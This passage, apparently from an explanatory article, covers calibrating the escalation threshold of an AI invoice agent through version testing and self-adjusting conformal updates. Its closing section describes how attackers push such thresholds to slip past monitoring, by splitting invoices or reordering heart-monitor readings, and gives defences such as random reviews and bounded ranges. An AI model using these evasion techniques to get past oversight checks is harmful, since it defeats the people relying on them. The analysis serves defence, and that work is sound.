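### Testing a new version of the agent

A new model version changes q, and possibly the cost and the risk of damage. The company can anticipate this change, so it can test the new version on a fixed set of past cases before switching. Testing 500 past invoices at $2 each costs $1,000, plus a clerk's time to check the disagreements. If the true accuracy is about 95%, 500 cases will usually measure it to within two percentage points, and the right threshold moves by the same amount as q. With 500 invoices per percentage point, a threshold that is two points off wastes about $500 a day, so the test soon pays for itself.

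The set should include both the invoices the code escalated and those just above the threshold, which the agent should start receiving if q has risen. If the agent decides for itself when to ask a person, the company should also remeasure that decision, since two models in one family differed by 38 points in their threshold for asking.

Saeed and colleagues built a similar test for updates to their decision models. It accepts an update only if the new version does significantly better on 80 new cases and loses no more than five points on older kinds of cases. For the smaller model, the test accepted every useful update and rejected every update made from data in which nothing had changed. For the larger model, it rejected an update that had gained between 2.5 and 7.5 points, because 80 cases were too few to confirm a gain that small. The larger model ended 0.4 to 1.4 points less accurate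 than models that received every update.

After accepting an update, they certified new thresholds with 160 cases for each kind of data. On familiar tasks, the larger model then had an error rate of 4.7%, within the 10% limit, but the smaller model's was 11.6%. On financial news, the new thresholds let the two models answer only 1% and 7% of cases, and 40% and 27% of those answers were wrong. So a better model can still exceed its error limit if its threshold is certified hastily.

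A company can't always decline an update, because model providers retire old versions. When that happens, the company can start the new version with read-only permissions and leave the threshold where it is until enough cases have accumulated to adjust it. The agent can't do much damage in the meantime, even if the threshold is a few points off.

### Thresholds that update themselves

Instead of recalibrating at intervals, a program can adjust the threshold after every verdict. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a widely used method for conformal prediction. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, give a simple form of the update:

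new threshold = old threshold + η(e − α)

Here α is the target error rate, e is 1 if the last list missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and η is the step size. A miss raises the threshold by η(1 − α), which makes later lists longer. A success lowers it by ηα. The two movements balance when the share of misses is exactly α, so the threshold keeps moving until it reaches that point. If scores lie between 0 and B, the average error rate after T verdicts differs from α by at most

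(B + η)/(ηT)

This holds for any sequence of cases, including one that an opponent chooses, as long as the verdicts are correct.

The invoice company could use the same update for its escalation threshold. Each day it would review 300 random invoices and count an error whenever the code had kept an invoice and got it wrong. With a target of 0.1% and a step size of 0.05, one error raises the threshold by about 0.05, from 0.91 to 0.96. At 500 invoices per percentage point, that adds 2,500 agent runs a day, and undoing the increase takes about 1,000 error-free reviews. Even with jumps this large, the formula guarantees an average error rate no more than 0.1 percentage points above the target only after 21,000 reviews, or 70 days. A step size of 0.5 would shorten this to ten days, but a single error would then send almost everything to the agent. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction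 with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès reduce the problem by running several step sizes in parallel and combining them.

A self-adjusting threshold can also meet its error target by listing almost every possible answer. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a language model answered questions with ten options each, and the questions then shifted towards philosophy. After the shift, the lists produced with a fixed threshold left out the right answer 48.6% of the time. A self-adjusting threshold reduced this to 10.7%, close to its 10% target, but its lists contained an average of 8.89 of the ten options. The average was 8.84 even without the shift. A system that escalated whenever the list had more than one option would have sent nearly every question to the agent.

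The update responds only to errors, so it can't correct for a change in costs. If an agent run becomes cheaper, the right error target falls, but the program keeps using the old one until someone changes α.

Wrong verdicts are a more serious problem. If the clerk who reviews invoices wrongly marks 1% of correct ones as errors, the threshold keeps rising until the code handles only about 10% of invoices, because 1% of 10% is the 0.1% target. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in an image-sorting task, where the lists of options grew longer as they randomly reversed a larger share of the verdicts. One of their repairs ignores verdicts that can't be true, such as a reported miss when the list contained every option.

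Unreported errors have the opposite effect and lower the threshold, as they did when the team tuned it on the log. Suppose the company skips the reviews, counts every undisputed payment as correct and hears of only one error in 20. Even if the code kept all 100,000 invoices and got 1,000 wrong, the company would hear of only 50 errors. The reported rate would be 0.05%, below the target of 0.1%, so the threshold would fall until the code escalated nothing.

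### Drift caused on purpose

Someone who supplies many of the cases can push a self-adjusting threshold in a chosen direction. In the example with undisputed payments, each correct invoice lowers the threshold by 0.00005. A supplier who splits its genuine orders into 2,000 small, correct invoices lowers it by 0.10, from 0.91 to 0.81. The supplier can then send a fraudulent invoice that scores 0.85, which the trigger would have escalated before. The lower threshold also lets through other suppliers' errors, which raise it again only once somebody reports them.

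Random reviews make this much harder. If only the 300 daily random reviews move the threshold, the supplier would need to submit about 670,000 correct invoices to get 2,000 of them reviewed.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested gradual attacks on detectors that continually learn what normal signals look like. The attacker sent a series of signals, each slightly closer to the one it wanted the detector to accept. This worked for small attacks. For larger ones, the researchers couldn't retrain the detector without setting off an alert, either on one of the intermediate signals or on a sample of clean data held back for checking. A company can copy the clean-data check by keeping a fixed set of checked invoices, including some that must always escalate, and testing every new threshold on it before use.

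Attackers can also move a threshold without adding or altering any cases. *ConformalShift* (Vashagh and Vashagh, 2026) describes an attack on a simulated heart monitor that adjusts its thresholds as doctors' verdicts arrive. The monitor uses conformal prediction to catch dangerous heartbeats that its main classifier labels as normal. The threshold for each type of dangerous beat falls slightly after a catch and rises after a miss. The attacker delays or reorders genuine readings so that more catches and fewer misses take effect just before the target beat, which makes the threshold lower when that beat arrives.

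In one successful attack, the new order lowered the threshold from 0.959 to 0.880. The monitor flagged a beat as possibly dangerous only if it scored at or below the threshold, so it missed the target beat, which scored 0.906. On held-out test recordings, the attack hid four of six target beats with one classifier and six of ten with another, while random reordering hid 4% and 12% respectively. On a second set of recordings, the attack hid five of 15 with each classifier. These samples are small, and the attack reorders events over a short period instead of slowly changing the traffic. Still, it shows that an attacker can move a threshold using genuine data with correct verdicts.

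Suppliers choose when to send their invoices, so an invoice program could be open to the same kind of attack. Its owner could update the threshold once a day, using all of that day's verdicts, so that their order within the day makes no difference. The attack on the heart monitor also weakened when readings could move less. It hid four of the six beats when readings could move up to eight places, but only one when they could move up to four.

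Limiting how far the program can move the threshold restricts what any of these attacks can achieve. If the program must ask a person before setting the threshold outside the range 0.88 to 0.94, the supplier's invoice with a score of 0.85 still escalates. The same limits slow the response to a real change, so the person who receives the request needs recent audit results to tell a real change from an attack.
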